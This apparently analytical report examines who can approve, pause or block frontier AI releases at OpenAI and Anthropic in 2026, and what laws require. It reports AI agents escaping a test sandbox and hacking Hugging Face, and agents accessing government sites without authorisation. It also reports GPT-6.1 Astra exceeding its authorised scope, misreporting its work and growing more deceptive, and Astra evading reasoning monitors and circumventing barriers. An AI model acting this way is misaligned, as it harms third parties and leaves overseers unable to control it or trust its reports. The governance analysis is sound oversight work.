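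The best evidence of how this works in practice is Kolter's testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said that the SSC had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, that its requests for more data before a "final review" had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. This is good evidence that the committee looks at some models before launch and that the company listens to it. However, Kolter was describing his own committee and did not give reasons for the delays. Since nobody resisted, his testimony also doesn't show what would happen if the chief executive refused a request.

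### The criticism of September 2026

Not For Private Gain acknowledged those delays but doubted that the SSC could supervise a company of OpenAI's size. The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the critics found no public evidence that the non-profit employed anyone to help them. The critics noted that Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second such director, but the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

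Bret Taylor, the chair of both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization". The critics took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the non-profit as a safety overseer. Taylor was answering a question about whether the non-profit had its own safety researchers, so he may have meant something narrower.

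In their most serious example, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI repaired a server that the agents had crashed on 4 July and resumed the tests three days later. The critics could not establish whether anyone had told the SSC about the earlier escapes. The case shows a limit of a process built mainly around releases, since staff made the important choices weeks before the SAG or the SSC had any launch to consider.

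Their complaint that the framework was out of date appears justified. Version 2 commits OpenAI to reviewing the framework at least once a year, yet 17 months later it still did not mention the new corporate structure or the SSC's power to halt a release. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level, but version 2 was still in force in September 2026 when OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI therefore had to devise the safeguards as it went.

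OpenAI kept its older process when it introduced the Frontier Governance Framework, which weakens the critics' claim that the newer policy is a retreat. The newer policy refers readers to Appendix B for how OpenAI governs releases, and in announcing it OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The critics are right that the newer policy omits several commitments, such as the halt at the Critical level and the SAG's duty to judge whether safeguards are sufficient. Their objection about enforcement is stronger, because OpenAI can face penalties in California for breaking the newer policy, but it is uncertain how far those penalties apply to commitments that appear only in the older one.

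California's attorney general sued both OpenAI and its non-profit on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

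OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His reply is relevant to whether OpenAI took the incident seriously, but it does not address how much the directors knew or what they could have stopped.

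### The framework at the end of 2026

OpenAI accepted in August 2026 that the Preparedness Framework needed changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was preparing a new version while tightening the controls on its research systems and holding back its largest planned training run. The new version had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September. In mid-November, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* still described the framework as a mix of scalable automated tests and deeper expert assessments, as in version 2. This is weak evidence that version 2 remained in force, since a new version could easily keep the same tests.

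OpenAI's later publications pay more attention to the stages before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, each document would be a "safety case", a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI was working on a framework to turn these practices into rules, but did not present it as the promised rewrite.

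On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests whether they behave as intended and monitors them closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale.

A safety case for training would address the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but somebody must have the authority to reject the safety case and stop the run. If OpenAI applies the arrangement in Appendix B to training, that person will be the chief executive or a delegate, and the directors will need to hear about the run while it can still be stopped.

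## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026: one model released, one withheld

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated Critical for cybersecurity, but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. On 28 September, it confirmed that it was withholding the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the newer model had acted outside its authorised scope and misreported its own work.

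### From the first warning to the release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and the company was already tightening its research controls when it began to worry about Astra. Astra played no part in the break-in, but the new controls covered it too. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the first warning to the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from recent tests that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The company confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and published most of its evidence on launch day in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model.

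| Date (2026) | Step | Who publicly owned it |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 August | First warning: OpenAI cannot rule out the Critical level | OpenAI, with no person named |
| 7 August | Paused work: OpenAI stops internal uses of Astra that fall short of its new security rules | OpenAI; Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, later discussed the rules with the press |
| August | Evidence: automated tests and attacks on real software | OpenAI's security experts and Irregular, an outside security company |
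| August | Safeguards: training to refuse, monitoring and restricted access | OpenAI, with no person named |
| By 3 September | Decision: the safeguards are sufficient for release | The SAG and "OpenAI leadership" |
| 3 September | Announcement | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president |

The strongest evidence for the rating came from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra real software to attack in a laboratory, without suggesting any ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a widely used web browser. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

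Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target. One route to the Critical level requires success against many hardened systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short. OpenAI still chose the more cautious rating, even though doing so delayed a product it wanted to sell.

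Astra's safeguards depend on who is using it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its standard settings completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration attack, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for verified cybersecurity defenders. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for such advanced work, and Daybreak Blue users were due to get access later. OpenAI also trained Astra to resist requests written to trick it. Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests of this kind, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

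A separate monitoring system reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause a task that appears to exceed the user's instructions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this system might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. The company therefore accepted some inconvenience to customers in order to release the model.

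### Who approved the release

OpenAI described the decision in one sentence of the system card. An internal Safeguards Report "informed our Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. If OpenAI followed its Preparedness Framework, Sam Altman or someone he had chosen approved the release. OpenAI did not say in that sentence who gave the approval, whether the advisory group had attached conditions, or whether any of the group's members had disagreed.

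Brockman was the public face of the launch. He ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). His presenting the model to reporters does not show that he approved its release.

The role of the directors is even less clear. OpenAI's posts about Astra on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the board or the SSC, and neither does the *Safety overview* (2026) it published at launch. The SSC may have reviewed the model in private, as it had reviewed some earlier ones, but these documents do not show whether the committee approved OpenAI's first Critical release, questioned it or only heard about it.

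### The rule to halt development

In August, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra rather than stopping it entirely, although the framework's default for a Critical model is a halt until the company has worked out safeguards. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a company post of 18 August, some training and testing of Astra already met the new security requirements and continued, while a significant number of other tasks remained on hold.

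Whether this broke the rule depends on whether the rule took effect when OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical or when it confirmed the rating. OpenAI did not confirm the rating until 1 September, and by then it believed it had the safeguards it needed. If the rule took effect only on confirmation, Astra was never officially Critical without those safeguards. However, a halt is meant to stop work on a dangerous model before anyone knows how to contain it, and OpenAI had suspected since 6 August that Astra was such a model. A company that could keep working until it formally confirmed its suspicion would have a reason to delay confirming it.

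In OpenAI's defence, staff cannot test safeguards on a model they aren't allowed to run, so a complete halt would have stopped some of the work needed to end it. A better rule would probably name the kinds of work that may continue during a halt, such as safety testing in isolated systems, and who can authorise them. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work when it moved tasks to its new, more secure systems.

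OpenAI's judgement was hard to check because of when it published its standard. It had described its new research controls in August, but it set out its requirements for releasing a Critical model in the same post where it declared that Astra met them. It released the model two days later. Outside experts had no chance to say whether the standard was high enough before OpenAI applied it.

### The case for release and its critics

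OpenAI justified the release by arguing that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", the test in the framework. It added that advanced models should help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. *Path to Astra* does not use the marginal risk argument, so the case for release depends on how well the safeguards work.

Some of the press coverage was sceptical. Fadilpašić (2026) wrote in the headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* that the company "releases it anyway" because of the "years of research and big bets" behind it. That isn't the reason OpenAI gave in its safety documents, and it would be a poor reason to release a dangerous model. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* called the model controversial in its headline, but noted that the standard version refuses ordinary users' requests to attack hardened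 systems.

OpenAI's own findings support a more serious objection. The company disclosed in its safety overview that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on when it released the model. OpenAI replied that it regards the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and that Astra broke restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reasonable answer if the behaviour tests are reliable. But on 9 September, six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

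### Who could stop training

The pauses of 2026 show more clearly who can stop work at OpenAI than who can approve a release. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI describes automated monitors for training and for tests in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

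Under this arrangement, work stops when there is doubt, and nothing in OpenAI's description requires the teams to ask an executive first. However, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting the activity, so up to an hour could pass before anyone has to intervene. The monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, which gives the company a continuing reason to reduce the monitoring.

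OpenAI ordered several larger pauses as a company:

- After the July incident, it stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and then decided task by task which could resume.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training.
- It held back its largest planned training run, which was for future versions of Astra, until 28 August.
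- In September, it paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press (2026).

According to Business Today, Glaese told reporters in August that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. She was explaining the policy, and neither she nor OpenAI's posts identified who had ordered the pauses. OpenAI wrote that "we restarted" the large run once the new requirements were in place, but it did not name the person or committee that had checked. Restarting a run is more like approving a release than like stopping a run, because a mistaken restart puts a dangerous system back into operation.

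### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to run ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and to handle harder tasks with less human help. OpenAI has published far less about the decision to withhold it than about the decision to release GPT-6 Astra. Most of the known details come from a Wall Street Journal report and OpenAI's response to it. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers both.

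| Date (2026) | Step | Who publicly owned it |
|---|---|---|
| No date given | First warning | OpenAI's researchers, unnamed |
| Week before 28 September | Paused work: the general pause in training OpenAI's most advanced models, which it did not attribute to this one | OpenAI, with no person named |
| Before 28 September | Evidence: internal tests of safety and alignment | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems, summarised the results |
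| No date given | Safeguards: no added protections announced for this model | No one |
| By 28 September | Decision: no October release | OpenAI, with no person named |
| 28 September | Announcement: OpenAI confirms the Journal's report | Jain |

Jain said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive than the previous version, and the Associated Press reported that it had become more persistent. Greater persistence may explain why the good and bad results came together, since a model that gives up less easily will finish more tasks and may also try harder to get round a barrier it should respect.

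Jain explained the decision, but her quoted remarks do not show that she made it. Her department may have had the authority to stop the release itself, or it may have advised Altman, who then agreed. Neither news report mentions the SAG, the SSC or the board in connection with the decision.

The reports also differ on how final the decision was. The Associated Press called it a delay, Stanciuc wrote that OpenAI had called off the release, and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a choice not to release. Cancellation fits better with the Journal's account, in which OpenAI planned to make its next models safer instead of releasing this one. OpenAI still released another model in the 6.1 series, GPT-6.1 Sol from its lower-cost line, the next day.

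GPT-6 Astra also misbehaved in its tests. When it met a warning or a barrier, it looked for a way round in 19% of trials, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated office work designed to provoke mistakes, it caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in 3.4% of cases without special instructions, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor. OpenAI therefore accepted some misconduct in a model that had clearly improved on its predecessor. According to the Journal, GPT-6.1 Astra got worse on honesty.

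OpenAI has not published the standard it applied to GPT-6.1 Astra. It may require each model to behave at least as well as the last one, or it may have a fixed limit that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded. The framework has detailed thresholds for hacking and biology but none for honesty or for staying within instructions. OpenAI's staff deserve credit for holding back a flagship product under an unpublished standard the day before the company's annual developer conference. But executives could lower such a standard without anyone outside the company knowing.

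### What a severity-only rule would have sent to the board

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the company's highest formal danger level, and then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved in ordinary use. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra do not give its cybersecurity rating, but as the successor to a Critical model, it was probably about as good at hacking. The danger level therefore does little to explain why the two decisions differed.

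If OpenAI had needed the board's approval only for models that could cause severe harm, GPT-6 Astra would have gone to the directors. They would have had to decide whether restricted access and imperfect monitoring were enough for a model that could break into a hardened operating system, which is the kind of question a board should answer.

GPT-6.1 Astra might also have gone to the board, depending on how OpenAI wrote the rule. If every Critical model needed a vote, the board would have considered it because of its hacking skills. If only a new level of danger needed a vote, the product team could have presented GPT-6.1 Astra as an update to a model the board had already approved, much as the framework's exemption for repeat releases allows.

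OpenAI said Astra could cause severe harm in two ways, through deliberate misuse and through unauthorised action by the model itself. A model skilled at hacking is more dangerous if it ignores its instructions, so a board reviewing a Critical model would also need to see the results on scope and honesty.

The rule would fail for a weaker model with the same faults. An assistant that falsely claims to have checked a spreadsheet, or sends an email without permission, rarely does serious harm to any one person, but small rates of misconduct add up. OpenAI simulated 50,319 of its own staff's coding tasks and flagged GPT-5.6 Sol for higher-severity misbehaviour 66 times, or about 1.3 times per thousand tasks. At that rate, a product handling ten million tasks a day would produce about 13,000 such cases daily. OpenAI cautions that its staff use the models differently from its customers, so the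 true figure could be much higher or lower.

A severity-only rule could also miss a new use of a model the board had already approved. On 29 September, OpenAI added an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on that model. OpenAI described them as built on existing abilities, so the rule would not require the directors to vote again. Yet an always-on agent has more opportunities to exceed its instructions than an assistant that waits for a question, and its user is less likely to be watching when it does.

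## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: when the board and the trust must approve

Anthropic requires its board and its outside trust to approve some decisions about dangerous models. Whether a decision goes to them depends on the argument for going ahead, rather than on how severe the harm could be or how many people it could reach. The requirement is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, first published in September 2023. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026.

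The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a separate body of five trustees. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust is designed to keep its trustees from having a financial interest in the company.

### How Anthropic approves a Risk Report

The most important document under the RSP is the Risk Report, in which Anthropic describes the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The ordinary procedure has four steps.

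1. *Drafting.* Staff experts assess the risks and write the report.
2. *Criticism.* Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. *Decision.* The chief executive and the RSO read the report and the criticism. They make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or release that follow from it.
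4. *Notification.* They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the LTBT.

The RSO has a stronger position than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which only makes recommendations. If the chief executive and the RSO must both approve a plan, either can block it. But Anthropic does not explain what happens when they disagree, and the RSO works for a company the chief executive runs.

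The board and the trust learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. But they also receive the internal criticism, so they can see what the company's experts doubted.

### The exception for marginal risk

The procedure changes when Anthropic relies on a marginal risk argument, which compares the risk from its own models with the risk that other developers' models already pose. If this analysis "plays a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If either body does nothing, the report is not approved. OpenAI's framework also allows a marginal risk argument, but leaves the decision with executives.

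There are good reasons to treat this argument with suspicion. Every developer can point to every other developer, so each release can seem to add little while the total danger keeps growing. A company making the argument has also usually conceded that the danger is high. Anthropic must then add four things to the report:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
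- what benefits would come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

It makes sense for directors and trustees to share responsibility for a decision like that. But decisions that don't involve competitors can be just as dangerous.

### The same model under two arguments

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen. Its experts estimate that, with all safeguards working, the chance that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe is 1 in 2,000 each year. They also believe the risk from models like this across the industry is high.

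In one draft of the Risk Report, the experts argue that the model will speed up vaccine research and help governments detect outbreaks, and that these benefits outweigh the risk. The chief executive and the RSO can approve this draft by themselves.

In another draft, the experts argue that withholding the model would hardly make anyone safer, because two competitors already sell equally capable models with weaker safeguards. That argument means the board and the trust must approve. The model, its safeguards, the estimated risk and the people in danger are the same in both drafts. Even if the risk were ten times higher, the first draft would need approval only from the two executives.

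An executive in a hurry could therefore avoid a vote by asking for a report that concentrates on benefits. This needn't involve lying, since most releases have several reasons and somebody has to choose which to emphasise.

In Anthropic's defence, a release becomes harder to justify by its benefits alone as the risk rises, so many of the most dangerous cases will probably involve comparisons with competitors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. The exception may therefore cover some severe cases indirectly, but only if the people writing the report are candid about their reasons.

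Anthropic probably did not need the exception in the summer of 2026, because a company that can show its risk is low has no reason to point to its competitors. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of that August's Risk Report with access to private data and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

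### Who decides what counts as a "major role"

Version 3.4 does not define a "major role" or specify who decides whether an argument has played one. The question presumably goes to the RSO, who has a general duty to make "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The RSO is also one of the two people who can approve an ordinary report, and so would be deciding whether those two need anyone else's consent.

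Anthropic must include the four extra items when it justifies a decision "partly" by marginal risk, but it needs approval from the board and the trust only when that analysis plays a "major role". A report could therefore contain a long comparison with competitors without the decision needing their approval. The directors would see the comparison afterwards and could object, but the model might already be in use.

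Anthropic has a better rule for deciding whether the public version of a report leaves out too much. A report counts as "significantly redacted" if any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that it is, so none of them can stop the others from raising the issue. The same rule would work for marginal risk if the directors and trustees saw the report before the executives acted on it.

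### What happens between Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. At its 2026 pace of one launch every three to four weeks, it could make four to eight launches between reports. Each report covers the models that were publicly available on a stated date, up to 30 days before publication. By the time the board and the trust vote on a report, people may have been using the models it covers for months.

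In the meantime, if Anthropic releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days if it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of automated research or "high-stakes misalignment". The latter means that a model with access to sensitive systems could sabotage them.

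Neither rule gives the board a vote. The RSO's duties include approving relevant development and deployment decisions, so the RSO is the only approver the policy clearly names for a release between reports.

The exception for marginal risk does not make clear whether the board and the trust must approve a release made between Risk Reports. It requires approval of "the Risk Report", but Anthropic publishes its analyses of individual models separately. Suppose a competitor releases a poorly protected model two weeks after a Risk Report, and two weeks later Anthropic cites that model to justify a release of its own. One could argue that the board and the trust must approve first, because a marginal risk argument played a major role in the decision, or that they have nothing to approve until the next Risk Report, which might be months away. Anthropic could resolve this by extending the exception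 to analyses of individual models.

In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must review important internal deployments since the last report, explain how it decided on them and consider whether they still seem reasonable. This review could improve later decisions, but it comes too late to prevent the deployments it covers.

### Other powers of the board, the trust and staff

The board and the trust have several other rights under version 3.4.

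| Matter | Chief executive and RSO | Board | LTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve | Hears afterwards | Hears afterwards |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major role | Approve | Must also approve | Must also approve |
| Change to the RSP | Propose | Approves | Gives its views |
| Choice of outside reviewers | No separate right | Gives its views | Must approve |
| Extra outside review of a report | No separate right | No separate right | Can demand one |
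| Staff reports of noncompliance | The RSO investigates and responds | Gets quarterly updates and prompt notice of serious cases | No separate right |

The trust gained its two powers over outside review in April 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). These powers let trustees who doubt a Risk Report ask independent experts to examine it, instead of relying on the staff who wrote it. The reviewers must have no financial interests in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information.

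An outside review may arrive too late to affect a vote, because the directors don't have to wait for it. Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and it asks for comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the trust asks for one or if a significantly redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches twice its normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and even greater acceleration likely to follow. Doubling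 the rate means making two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if a measure of training scale normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Anthropic could therefore argue that the compulsory review does not apply, because it has crossed the threshold as a company but does not yet have a "highly capable" model.

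In its voluntary review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of 2. The review was a useful outside check on a close judgement, but METR published it almost four months after 15 July.

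Employees provide a faster check. At least 200 of them must receive the full Risk Report, and all staff with regular clearance get a copy with minimal redactions. Before version 3.4 of the policy, everyone with regular clearance got the full report. Anthropic said it made the change because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and they can take a complaint to an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). If the complaint is about the RSO, they can take it to a board member. An employee who believed that competitors were the real reason for a release could therefore tell a director that the executives had wrongly avoided a vote.

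### What changed from version 2.2

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and the RSO also made the final decision. Staff gave them reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and Anthropic sought comments from internal and external experts. They had to share any decision to deploy a model with the board and the trust before moving forward. Under Version 3.4, they must share their decision promptly after approving a Risk Report. In ordinary cases, both versions require them only to notify the directors, but Version 2.2 gave the directors a chance to object before a release.

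The executives also had less discretion under the older policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first RSP set capability levels with matching safeguards and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic says that under its previous policy it promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The executives had to decide whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough. They now also decide whether the model's benefits justify the remaining risk, a much broader question with no fixed standard.

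### The case for version 3 and its critics

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It also promises to delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. It may also pause at any other time.

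Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, Anthropic is more honest in the new policy about how much the old one could bind it.

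Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had nevertheless broken promises others had relied on. He credited the company for admitting the change in advance, but thought the change would make future agreements between AI companies and governments harder. This is a fair reply to Karnofsky, because people can reasonably rely on a promise even if its terms allow the company to withdraw it.

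In his second article on the policy, Mowshowitz called it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, and concluded that outsiders mostly have to trust Anthropic. He still thought some parts mattered, including "veto points" for executives, the board and the trust on big advances in capability. In version 3.4, however, the board and the trust get a veto only if the executives rely heavily on marginal risk, so a big advance is not enough by itself.

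Both sides have a point about competition. A company that pauses alone may achieve little, but a company that profits from releasing models also has an incentive to believe this. Requiring approval from people outside management is a sensible protection against that bias, so it matters a great deal that the RSO can probably decide when their approval is required.

### How much power the trust has

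The trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, but it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees disliked his release decisions, they would have to persuade the directors to act or replace them with directors who would.

Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trust's right to demand an expert review partly answers this criticism, because it lets trustees seek technical knowledge they lack.

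The trust's approval is still valuable because the board is not fully separate from management. Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, is Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October 2026 were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Version 3.4 of the policy gives approval rights to the whole board and does not mention this committee.

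The trust's veto over marginal risk arguments is less secure than its power to elect directors. The board must consult the trust before changing the RSP but does not need its agreement, so it could remove the veto even if the trustees objected. The trustees could respond by replacing directors, but that would be a drastic way to settle a dispute about one release. Anthropic could protect the veto by requiring the trust's consent to any change that reduces the trust's powers.

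### Harms outside the policy

The RSP would not apply to the popular assistant that costs its users 10 billion dollars a year in total, because that loss, though large, does not threaten human existence or destabilise global systems. Staff would have no reason to put the loss in a Risk Report, so it would not reach the board under either the ordinary procedure or the exception.

Anthropic says that it also cares about other risks and addresses them through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and research can reveal a problem, but neither gives anyone the right to stop a release. The RSP does not name anyone to decide whether a harm below the catastrophic level should delay a release. The chief executive could presumably decide under his ordinary authority. A product team could also decide by default if nobody had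 told it to refer such cases to someone more senior.

Anthropic has good reason to keep the policy narrow, since a Risk Report on every possible harm would be long and hard to review. But it could add a short rule on who decides the cases the policy doesn't cover, without expanding the report.

### Whether embedded evaluators can stop a release

In September 2026, Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down, and Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, distinguished these evaluators from METR's review, which had begun earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him as saying that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture and are better placed to point out problems.

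McCandlish did not say that the embedded evaluators could delay a training run or a release. Evaluators who can only inspect and report might still influence a decision, especially if they could take concerns directly to the board and the trust while the executives were considering it. Version 3.4, which predates the promise, does not give them the right to do that. Anthropic redacted much of METR's work to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster, so the public may not learn everything that embedded evaluators find.

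On 30 November, Amodei called for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, Scripps News reports. Such a legal requirement could let outsiders hold back a model, depending on what happened if the model failed the tests.

Anthropic was also considering changes to the RSP to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Until it makes them, the chief executive and the RSO can approve the Risk Report for models it releases after the current pause, unless their approval relies heavily on what competitors have done.

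## What laws and the White House accord require of company boards

Anthropic and OpenAI chose who approves a release, as American law allows. California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, but let them decide who approves releases. The European Union's code of practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to divide responsibility for risk between executives and a board-level body. Delaware's courts expect directors to have a system that brings serious dangers to their attention, which is a different duty from approving each product.

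| Rule | Date of effect | Who must approve a release | Record | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | The company chooses | Published framework, plus a report on each new or substantially modified model | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | The company chooses | Much as in California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | The company chooses | Much as in California | Yearly, from 2028 at the earliest |
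| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Related legal duties since 2 August 2025 | The company chooses, but must assign ownership and oversight of risk | Framework and model reports, sent to the regulator | Outside model tests, with exceptions |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signed 29 September 2026 | The company chooses; a board committee oversees | Reports to the board committee | Yes |

### California's SB 53

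California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

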